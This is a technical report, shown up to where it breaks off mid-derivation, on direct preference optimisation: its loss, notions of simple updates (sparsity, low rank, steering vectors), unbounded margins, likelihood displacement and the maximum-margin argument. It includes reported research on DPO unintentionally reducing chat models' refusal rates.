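# Implicit regularisation and low-rank structure in direct preference optimisation

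## How DPO works, and four meanings of a simple solution

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine the probability it gives each possible response to a prompt. DPO changes the weights so that the responses people preferred become more probable relative to the ones they rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

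In one of their experiments, they trained a model with 2.8 billion weights using a dataset of 170,000 comparisons. With so many more weights than comparisons, many different weight changes fit the same data, and training produces one of them. Implicit regularisation is a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that comes from the training procedure itself, not from a penalty in the loss (the quantity that training minimises). Several researchers have argued that DPO tends towards simple solutions in this way. They do not all mean the same thing by "simple", and a weight change can be simple in one sense and as complicated as possible in another.

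### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with a response $y^+$ that a labeller preferred and a response $y^-$ that the labeller passed over. In the standard set-up, both responses come from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses by raising their probability. DPO keeps a frozen copy of this model as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measures all change against it. Training alters a second copy, $\pi_\theta$, which starts out identical to the reference. Sometimes no suitable SFT model exists. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had responses from an unknown model, so they made a reference model by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses alone, which made the responses in the data reasonably probable under it.

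Turning labels into a training target takes an assumption about how labellers choose. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

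If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The derivation will use this property.

RLHF estimates the reward with a separate network and then looks for the model that maximises

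$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model generates. The second is a penalty proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same responses. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards responses whose reward estimates are unreliable, or reduce its output to a single high-scoring response.

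DPO's contribution is to solve this problem on paper. Suppose that the trained model could be any probability distribution whatever. Up to a constant factor and a term that no choice of model affects, the objective is then minus the KL divergence between the model and one particular distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big),$$

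and since a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, $\pi^*$ is the optimum. In words: take the reference model and tilt it towards high-reward responses, more steeply the smaller $\beta$ is. The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$, the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one, is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

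$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains for pair $i$ is the pair margin, $m_i$ in the notation of Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*:

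$$m_i(\theta) = \beta\,\big(o_i(\theta) - o_i^{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad o_i(\theta) = \log\big(p_i^+ / p_i^-\big).$$

Here $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the dispreferred response. The logarithm of their ratio, $o_i(\theta)$, is the log-odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one, and $o_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity under the reference model. The margin is $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised those log-odds. The model's probability for the label that the labeller actually gave is $\sigma(m_i)$, and choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable means minimising

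$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + e^{-m_i(\theta)}\big).$$

This DPO loss has the same form as the loss of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for sorting cases into two classes, and most of the theory of DPO's implicit regularisation builds on this similarity. DPO needs neither a separate reward network nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality, because each family of rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent amount contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability.

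### The weight on each pair

Training lowers the loss by small steps against its gradient. The derivative of $\log(1+e^{-m})$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so

$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla m_i, \qquad \nabla m_i = \beta\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid x_i)\big).$$

Each pair moves the model's weights in the direction that most quickly raises its own margin, and the factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ scales the size of that move. (The original paper gives the correct sign inside this factor in its main text but reverses it in the appendix.) At the start the model equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a factor of 0.5. The factor falls to 0.12 for a pair whose margin has reached 2, and below 0.01 at a margin of 5. For a pair that training has pushed the wrong way, to a margin of −2, it rises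 to 0.88. Pairs that the model has not yet fitted therefore come to influence training more than those it has. The factor never reaches zero, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights if some change to the weights can rank every pair correctly.

Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the factor can make the model degenerate. This is roughly what one would expect, since the log-probability of a dispreferred response has no lower bound and an unweighted update keeps pushing it down.

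The size of $\beta$ determines how far the log-odds must move before a pair stops having much effect on training. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, a margin of 2 requires the log-odds to rise by 20, which multiplies the odds by almost 500 million. Small changes can add up to a rise this large because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words). For two responses of 200 tokens each, an average shift of 0.05 per token, up in one and down in the other, is enough. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the log-odds need to rise by only 4. With a small $\beta$, pairs therefore affect training for longer and the model can move further from the reference, which fits the role of $\beta$ in the original objective as the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference.

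### Explicit and implicit regularisation

In RLHF the KL term is explicit regularisation, because it is a penalty in the objective. DPO has no separate KL term, but its derivation starts from an objective that has one, and that term still affects the loss through $\beta$ and the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. This report uses "implicit" differently and counts the influence of $\beta$ and the reference model as explicit, because changing either one changes the loss itself.

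A rough way to tell the two apart is to hold the loss and the data fixed and change only the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), the starting point, or the number of steps. If the final weights differ, they depend on the training procedure and not only on the loss.

The KL penalty is a poor explanation for simple weight changes because it compares only the probabilities of responses. Two weight changes that produce the same probabilities incur the same penalty, even if one alters ten weights and the other alters all of them. The closed-form optimum $\pi^*$ does not explain simple weight changes either, since it is a probability distribution whose derivation does not involve the weights. Allowing the probabilities to move only a little may well keep the overall weight change modest, but the penalty does not directly favour zeros or low rank.

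Other restrictions do act on the weights. A common one is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only an addition $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner dimension is 64, training adjusts about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank of the change cannot exceed 64, whatever the loss and the data. Low rank in a LoRA run therefore comes from an explicit constraint, though the method is so common that the low rank can be mistaken for a finding. Only a change concentrated in far fewer directions than the cap allows could be evidence of implicit regularisation.

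### Four kinds of simplicity

The update is the trained weights minus the starting weights. In the oldest meaning of "simple", which is also the closest to classical theory, the simplest update is the shortest one that fits the pairs, measured by Euclidean distance. Preferring short updates is equivalent to preferring large margins, provided that margins grow in proportion to the update. For example, an update of length 1 whose smallest pair margin is 0.1 must be stretched to length 10 to give every pair a margin of at least 1. If its smallest margin were 0.5, it would only need to be stretched to length 2. The shortest update that gives every pair a margin of at least 1 points in the maximum-margin direction, and Sasaki and Sato argue that DPO training converges to that direction. Proportionality is an approximation called the linearised model, which treats each pair margin as a linear function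 of the weight change.

One can also count the weights that changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, define the sparsity of an update as the fraction of weights that training leaves unchanged. They treat values that differ by at most $10^{-5}$ as equal, because computers store weights with limited precision.

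In a third sense, an update is simple if the change to each weight matrix has low rank. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, each of which turns an input vector into an output vector. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. LoRA guarantees that the changes have low rank, but ordinary training does not.

The fourth kind leaves the weights behind and concerns activations, the intermediate vectors that a model computes as it processes a text. Here DPO would be simple if it moved activations along only a few directions. The extreme version is a steering vector, one fixed vector added to the activations whatever the prompt. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, claim that this is in substance what DPO does, and *MetaSteer* (2026) writes the claim as

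$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx \mathbf{h}_0(x) + \alpha\, \mathbf{d}^{\star},$$

where $\mathbf{h}_0(x)$ is the final activation before training, $\mathbf{d}^{\star}$ is the shared direction and $\alpha$ is the distance moved. Part of the argument is exact. For two candidate next tokens after the same prompt, the difference in log-probability equals the inner product of the final activation with a vector $\mathbf{v}$, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. Moving the activation along $\mathbf{v}$ is therefore the quickest way to widen the gap. But $\mathbf{v}$ is different for each pair of tokens. That a single direction serves for all prompts is a further and much stronger claim, and for it *MetaSteer* relies on a local approximation from Raina and colleagues.

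### How they come apart

The shortest update can change more weights than necessary, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose that changing the weights by $a$ and $b$ gives a pair the margin $2a + b$, and that the target margin is 1. Changing only the first weight, by 0.5, reaches the target with an update of length 0.5. Changing the first by 0.4 and the second by 0.2 also reaches it, with a length of about 0.45, so the shorter update changes both weights. In general, the shortest update for a single pair changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the margin, so a preference for short updates does not by itself produce sparse ones. Sasaki and Sato must assume separately that each pair's gradient is zero for most weights to derive sparsity from margins.

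Sparsity and low rank are different properties. The 4×4 identity matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so 75% of its entries are zero. It still has full rank, because it returns every input unchanged and its output can vary in all four directions. A 4×4 matrix filled with ones has no zeros, but its rank is one because the four numbers in its output are always equal.

The same split appears in real models. Mukherjee and colleagues compared Tulu 8B, a released model with 8 billion weights, before and after DPO. By their measure, training left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, but the updates to its matrices had on average 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. An update can be sparse and still have nearly full rank. If a scattered fifth of the entries in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix change, each row of the update has about 800 non-zero entries in a different pattern, and the rows are almost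 certain to be linearly independent. LoRA tends to do the opposite. Its update to each matrix is the product of two thin matrices, which has low rank but normally no zeros, so nearly every weight in that matrix changes.

Rank has a defect as a measure, which is that it counts a minute direction and a dominant one alike. Singular values repair this. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which picks out one input direction, turns it into one output direction and stretches it by a factor, the singular value. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. After ordinary training that may be nearly all of them, even if a handful account for most of the change. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, therefore use the effective rank. Divide each singular value $s_i$ by their total to get shares $p_i$, and compute

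$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

The sum inside the exponential is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. The effective rank is exactly $k$ if $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it is close to 1 if one singular value is much larger than the others.

A matrix with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has rank 3. The shares of the singular values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.64, which gives an effective rank of about 1.9. A third common summary is the squared size of the matrix, which is the sum of its squared entries and equals the sum of its squared singular values. The first direction accounts for 64 parts out of 66, or 97%, of the squared size. The matrix therefore has three directions, about two, or to a good approximation one, depending on the measure.

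The measures disagree more when an update has many small singular values. One singular value of 10 followed by a hundred of 0.1 gives an effective rank of 20, although the first direction holds 99% of the squared size. Zhang and colleagues split each update into a spectral head, the part carried by the largest singular values, and a tail, which is the rest. Describing an update as "low-rank" means little without stating the measure and, for a LoRA run, the rank cap.

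A low-rank weight update also need not change activations in a simple way. A rank-one update to a matrix shifts that matrix's output along one fixed direction, but the size of the shift depends on the input and can be zero or negative, whereas a steering vector adds the same shift every time. A large model also has hundreds of matrices with non-linear operations between them, so a rank-one update to each could still move the final activations in many directions. Conversely, a full-rank update can produce a simple change in activations. If a matrix's inputs all lie close to a single line, the update will shift its outputs approximately along a single line, and the simplicity comes from the inputs rather than the update.

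## What the DPO loss leaves undecided

The DPO loss depends on the trained model only through the pair margins. On most preference datasets it sets no finite target for those margins, and it never determines the probabilities of the two responses separately. Both therefore depend on the training procedure.

### Margins without a limit

Preference data are separable if some weight change gives every pair a positive margin, and on such data the loss has no minimum at finite weights. In the linearised model, this is because doubling that weight change doubles every margin and so lowers the loss. If the smallest margin is 1, for example, the loss is at most 0.31. A change ten times as long brings the loss below 0.00005, and longer changes lower it further, though never to zero. The same is true of a real, nonlinear network whenever some path through its weight space makes all the margins grow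 without limit.

A larger $\beta$ does not help, because for any positive $\beta$ the loss approaches its lower limit of zero only as the log-odds go to infinity.

Contradictory comparisons can restore a minimum to the DPO loss. When a prompt has three responses and one label for each pair, the data are separable if the labels rank the responses. If the labels instead form a cycle (a over b, b over c, c over a), the three margins must add up to zero, because each is a difference between two of the same three scores. Raising one margin therefore lowers at least one other, and the loss is lowest when all three are zero. At this finite optimum, the policy keeps the reference model's odds between the three responses.

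### Unanimous and divided labels

Disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. Suppose that many people label the same pair and 80% of them prefer $y^+$. The average loss at margin $m$ is

$$0.8\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.2\log(1+e^{m}),$$

and its derivative is zero when $\sigma(m) = 0.8$, which gives $m = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general version: the best margin is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite if everyone agrees. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of log 4 means that training must multiply the odds of the preferred response by $4^{10}$, about a million. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is only 16, so here $\beta$ does hold the model near the reference. But a finite optimum can still be a very long way off. If 99% of annotators agree, the factor at $\beta = 0.1$ is about $10^{20}$.

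A model cannot always reach the best margin for every pair at once. If 80% of people prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c, scores that match both shares imply that 94% prefer a to c (odds of 16 to 1). If the true share is also 80%, no set of scores fits all three pairs, so minimising the loss leaves an error on at least one of them. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model does not remove this error.

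Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, used the case of unanimous preferences to argue against DPO. If everyone prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The closed-form optimum then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\tau$, their symbol for $\beta$. The KL penalty therefore gets weaker as preferences approach unanimity.

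They checked this on a toy problem with three responses, a model with three parameters, and one label per pair, with the labels forming a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top response at every value of $\tau$ they tried. In a second test, they report that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. This follows from the theory, but the dataset printed for that test is probably a misprint, because it has one label in each direction for a single pair, and training DPO on it would leave the policy at the reference.

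People often disagree about which response is better, but the DPO loss depends on the labels in the dataset, and a few labels can easily agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labels all agree 52% of the time, five agree 33% of the time and ten agree 11% of the time. A pair with only one label is always unanimous. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that some widely used public datasets have just one label per pair, and that on such data the minimisers of the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model. With the same 80% share, one pair in five would also carry the minority's label, and the loss would favour an unlimited margin in that direction.

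The argument assumes that the model can set each pair's margin independently. But a language model uses the same weights for all pairs, so two similar pairs with opposite labels partly act like two labels on one pair. Whether the data are separable then depends on whether the model can distinguish the two pairs. With billions of weights and a few hundred thousand pairs, it very likely could, given enough training. Most DPO runs, though, pass over the data only a few times and stop long before the loss gets close to its limit.

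### What keeps DPO near the reference

Models trained with DPO usually resemble their reference model, and more so at larger $\beta$. Hu and colleagues attribute this to constraints that the derivation of DPO leaves out: early stopping, weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero), the limits of the architecture and the precision of the arithmetic. A single pass through the data at a fixed step size can reach only some of the models that the architecture allows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also mention early stopping as a protection. They add that RLHF is further protected because, in practice, its separate reward model underfits the labels and never produces the infinite rewards that would fit them best.

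The proof that DPO solves the same problem as reward maximisation with a KL penalty assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution. Hu and colleagues prove that the two methods can have different solutions when the same constraint on the model applies to both. If training can reach the ideal distribution $\pi^*$, both methods select it. If it can't, each selects a substitute using a different measure of closeness to $\pi^*$. Hu and colleagues compare this difference to that between the two directions of the KL divergence. One direction mainly penalises a model for producing responses that are improbable under $\pi^*$, while the other penalises it for missing responses that are probable under $\pi^*$.

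Hu and colleagues tested the result on a problem with three responses, adding the same squared penalty on the policy to both objectives as a stand-in for weight decay. The two solutions coincided without the penalty and moved well apart as it grew. The theorem establishes only that a difference is possible, and a problem with three responses gives little idea of how large the difference would be in a language model. Still, the theorem undermines a common justification for DPO. On separable data the unconstrained solution ignores the reference, so a useful run has to be constrained, and the equivalence to reward maximisation then no longer holds in general. Hu and colleagues conclude that DPO's practical success cannot be attributed without reservation to its link with RLHF.

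### Losses with a stopping point

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Write $h_i$ for the rise in the log-odds of pair $i$ relative to the reference, so that DPO's margin is $\beta h_i$. IPO minimises the average of

$$\Big(h_i - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is a rise of 5 in the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 148. Overshooting is penalised as much as falling short by the same amount. If two responses start at 50% each and the labels are unanimous, the preferred one ends at 99.3% with $\tau = 0.1$ and at 62% with $\tau = 1$. DPO would take it to 100% in both cases.

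The target is the same for every labelled pair, including those on which the reference model was already optimal. Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that no loss in a broad family containing DPO and IPO can improve the model on prompts where the reference is poor without making it worse where the reference is optimal.

A finite target fixes the size of the margins but not the weights. In the linearised model, each $h_i$ is an inner product $g_i \cdot w$ between a fixed gradient $g_i$ and the weight change $w$. With more weights than pairs, infinitely many weight changes usually hit every target, and some may do so through a shortcut such as response length. Gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) from $w = 0$ finds the shortest of these weight changes, although the loss contains no penalty on the size of $w$. The gradient of the squared loss is always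 a weighted sum of the vectors $g_i$, so gradient flow from zero can only reach weighted sums of them, and exactly one such sum hits every target. Any other solution differs from it by a vector $u$ that has no effect on any pair and so is at right angles to every $g_i$. Adding $u$ therefore makes the weight change longer. In the earlier example of a pair with margin $2a + b$, the shortest solution changes both weights.

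Training with a hinge loss stops in another way. In SLiC, a method from 2023, the loss acts on a pair only while the gap between its log-probabilities is below a threshold. The solutions therefore fill a whole region, and training stops at the first one it reaches, which need not be the shortest. For example, take two pairs whose gaps are $a$ and $a + b$, both with a threshold of 1. Gradient flow from zero first moves along (2, 1), because both pairs are active. At $a = 2/3$, $b = 1/3$ the second pair reaches its threshold and stops contributing to the gradient, and the first pair then increases $a$ to 1. Training ends at (1, 1/3), although (1, 0) is shorter and meets both thresholds.

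DPO's logistic loss has no finite minimiser on separable data, so the weight change grows without bound and only its direction can converge. Classical theory predicts that direction.

### When both probabilities fall

A margin depends on the ratio between two probabilities, which can grow even while both probabilities shrink. In an example from the appendix of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' paper, the reference model gives three responses equal probability, but the comparisons involve only the first two. With unanimous labels and $\tau = 0.1$, IPO requires the first response to be 148 times as probable as the second. Probabilities of 66.2%, 0.4% and 33.3% satisfy this, and so do 0.99%, 0.007% and 99%. Both solutions have the same loss, although the second lowers the preferred response's probability from 33% to 1%.

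In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To rule out complicated causes, they used the smallest training problem they could. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with ten runs for each setting. The probabilities below show the largest average fall during training.

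| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of No; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of No; Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of Yes |
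| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

A model trained to say "No" instead of "Never" can thus become more likely to say "Yes". Razin and colleagues found similar results without the initial fine-tuning, and also with IPO. IPO's finite target doesn't prevent this because it limits the gap between the two probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

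Razin and colleagues found a more worrying case when they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model itself and labelled a refusal as better than a non-refusal. The models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and they used a separate reward model to rank those pairs. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The researchers accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction training, where DPO has a good record.

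### Why the preferred response loses probability

A short calculation shows when it happens. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred response. One small DPO step moves the weights along $g^+ - g^-$, so to a first approximation

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+) \propto \|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-) \propto \langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2.$$

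Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's log-probability depends on the gradient of the other. Suppose the squared gradient lengths are 1 for the preferred response and 4 for the dispreferred one, and the inner product is 1.5. The preferred log-probability then changes by −0.5 and the dispreferred by −2.5, so the gap widens by 2 while both fall. If the preferred response has the longer gradient, both can rise, which is a problem when the aim is to suppress an unsafe response. Yuan and colleagues observed both patterns on a summarisation dataset. They report that the dispreferred gradient is often longer, which makes it more likely that both fall. In simplified settings, they also show that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens.

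These equations give the first-order effect of any DPO step, but they do not explain why the inner product would be large in a particular model. Razin and colleagues look for the reason in the model's embeddings, treating each context's final activation (the hidden embedding) and each token's output vector as free parameters. For one-token responses, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the dispreferred token's. Other tokens gain probability to the extent that their output vectors align with this direction.

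If a single coordinate encoded agreement, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at 1, then No minus Never would be +1. This difference points towards agreement, so moving along it favours Yes most. The mechanism is the same in real output vectors, which have thousands of coordinates. Subtracting the vectors of two similar tokens cancels what they share, and the remainder may have little to do with the meaning of the preferred token.

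For longer responses they derive a score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the two responses, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \|S^+\|^2.$$

The score replaces the gradients in the entanglement condition with sums of embeddings, and a higher score predicts a larger fall. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a standard preference dataset by score and trained on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all the models, sets with higher scores produced larger falls. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor the similarity of their last embeddings predicted the falls. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores made refusals more frequent instead of less frequent. This worked with up to 15% of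 the pairs but failed beyond that, so it required discarding most of the data. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but refusals increased less.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different explanation. They tracked a range of responses during DPO and found that none of them gained probability, which raises the question of where it went. Their answer is the squeezing effect. Consider a model that chooses between several options, with a separate adjustable score for each, and a small training step of size $\eta$ that only pushes down option $y^-$. To first order, the log-probability of any other option $k$ changes by

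$$\eta\,\Big(\pi_k + \pi_{y^-} - \sum_j \pi_j^2\Big).$$

If the probabilities are 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and the step pushes down the 1% option, the sum of squares is 0.81, so the 90% option gains and the 6% and 3% options lose. With $\eta = 0.1$, the 6% option loses about 7% of its probability. The effect is stronger if the distribution is more peaked or the rejected option is less probable. Ren and Sutherland argue that this is the usual situation in off-policy DPO, where the responses come from another source and both have low probability under the model. Sampling responses from the model itself should then reduce the problem, which fits the better results that others have reported for on-policy training.

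However, squeezing cannot be the whole explanation. In the one-token experiments, the preferred token usually began with most of the probability, so squeezing should have favoured it. When two one-token responses follow the same prompt, DPO's upward push on one and downward push on the other also largely cancel. If each token had a separate score, the preferred token would always gain probability, so its fall must come from the overlap between the tokens' representations, as Razin and colleagues say. The drop in refusals also occurred with responses that the model had generated itself. Squeezing is more plausible for long responses, because their contexts differ after the first few tokens and the pushes no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated for such responses.

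Later papers offer more explanations, but the question remains open. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) traces DPO's weaknesses to its loss being more sensitive to the less probable response in a pair, which is typically the losing one. The analysis assumes that the gradients of different responses' scores are nearly at right angles, so it leaves out the overlap that the embedding account depends on. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes displacement to the preferences themselves. Won and colleagues argue that if the change needed to fit the labels is spread over many kinds of response, learning it flattens the model's distribution and takes probability from responses that used to be likely. They find this pattern in instruction-following data and suggest that it may be useful there. Squeezing predicts the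 opposite of a flatter distribution, so measuring where the probability goes would help decide between the two explanations. Won and colleagues also assume that the comparisons cover all possible responses, which removes the freedom in the three-response example.

Three papers develop the squeezing account further. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that process images as well as text. It attributes squeezing to losing responses that are too easy to reject, because the push against them remains large and noisy even when the loss on the pair is already small. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to a reinforcement-learning method and uses it to identify harmful tokens before each update. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest in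 the directions where the loss curves most steeply. It proposes sharpness-aware minimisation as a remedy, which discourages movement into steep regions by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. If that analysis is right, two runs on the same pairs with the same DPO loss can lower the probability of preferred responses by different amounts just because they use different optimisers.

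## The maximum-margin argument

On separable data, only the direction of DPO's weight change can converge, and a theorem about logistic regression identifies that direction. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, although the loss has no term for margins or the length of the weight vector. Sasaki and Sato apply the theorem to DPO by treating the margins as linear in the weights. Their derivation works for the linearised model, but it describes the limit of infinite training, and an ordinary DPO run may stop far from that limit.

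### The theorem for logistic regression

Logistic regression gives an example with features $x_n$ the score $w \cdot x_n$, and the sign of the score decides the class. If we reverse the features of every example in the negative class, a correct classification always means a positive score. The theorem has three conditions. Some $w$ must classify every example correctly, the steps must be small enough, and the loss must fall smoothly to zero with an exponential tail. The logistic loss meets the last condition because $\log(1+e^{-u})$ is very close to $e^{-u}$ when $u$ is large. From any starting point, the weights after $t$ steps are then

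$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } n.$$

The vector $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. It is also the solution of a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ for the rest. Since $\log t$ grows faster than the remainder, the direction of $w(t)$ converges to that of $\hat w$.

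The proof first shows that the weights diverge. Each example pushes $w$ along its own $x_n$, which has a positive component along any vector that separates the data, so the pushes cannot cancel at finite weights. But gradient descent with small steps on a smooth loss always drives the gradient to zero, which here requires every score to go to infinity.

Once the scores are large, the strength of each example's push is roughly $e^{-\text{score}}$, so the ratio between two examples' pushes grows rapidly as $w$ gets longer. Suppose two examples have scores of 1 and 1.5 per unit of length of $w$. The worse-fitted example pushes 7 times as hard at length 4 and 22,000 times as hard at length 20. Late in training, only the examples with the lowest scores still produce a noticeable gradient.

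The weights are the sum of all the pushes so far, so in the limit they become a positively weighted sum of these worst-fitted examples, whose scores are tied for lowest. These properties are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for the shortest vector with all scores at least 1, and only one vector satisfies them. This sketch assumes that the direction of the weights converges, which Soudry and colleagues prove separately.

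The exponential tail matters. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines which other losses lead to the same direction, and Soudry and colleagues report from follow-up work that losses with polynomial or heavier tails do not lead to it.

### From logistic regression to DPO

Sasaki and Sato begin with a first-order approximation of each pair margin around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

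$$m_i(\theta) \approx m_i(\theta_0) + \langle \Phi_i, \Delta\theta\rangle, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\big(\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_i^+\mid x_i) - \nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_i^-\mid x_i)\big).$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the update and $\Phi_i$ is the pair feature, the gradient of the pair's margin at the start of training. The approximation keeps $\Phi_i$ fixed from then on.

If training starts at the reference model, $m_i(\theta_0)$ is zero and the DPO loss becomes a logistic regression with the pair features as its examples. Each feature already points from the dispreferred response towards the preferred one, so none needs its sign reversed.

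Under gradient flow on the summed loss, the weights move at each moment along the sum of the features, each multiplied by its current factor $\sigma(-m_i)$. Adding up this movement from time 0 to time $T$ gives

$$\Delta\theta(T) = \sum_i A_i(T)\,\Phi_i, \qquad A_i(T) = \int_0^T \sigma(-m_i)\,dt.$$

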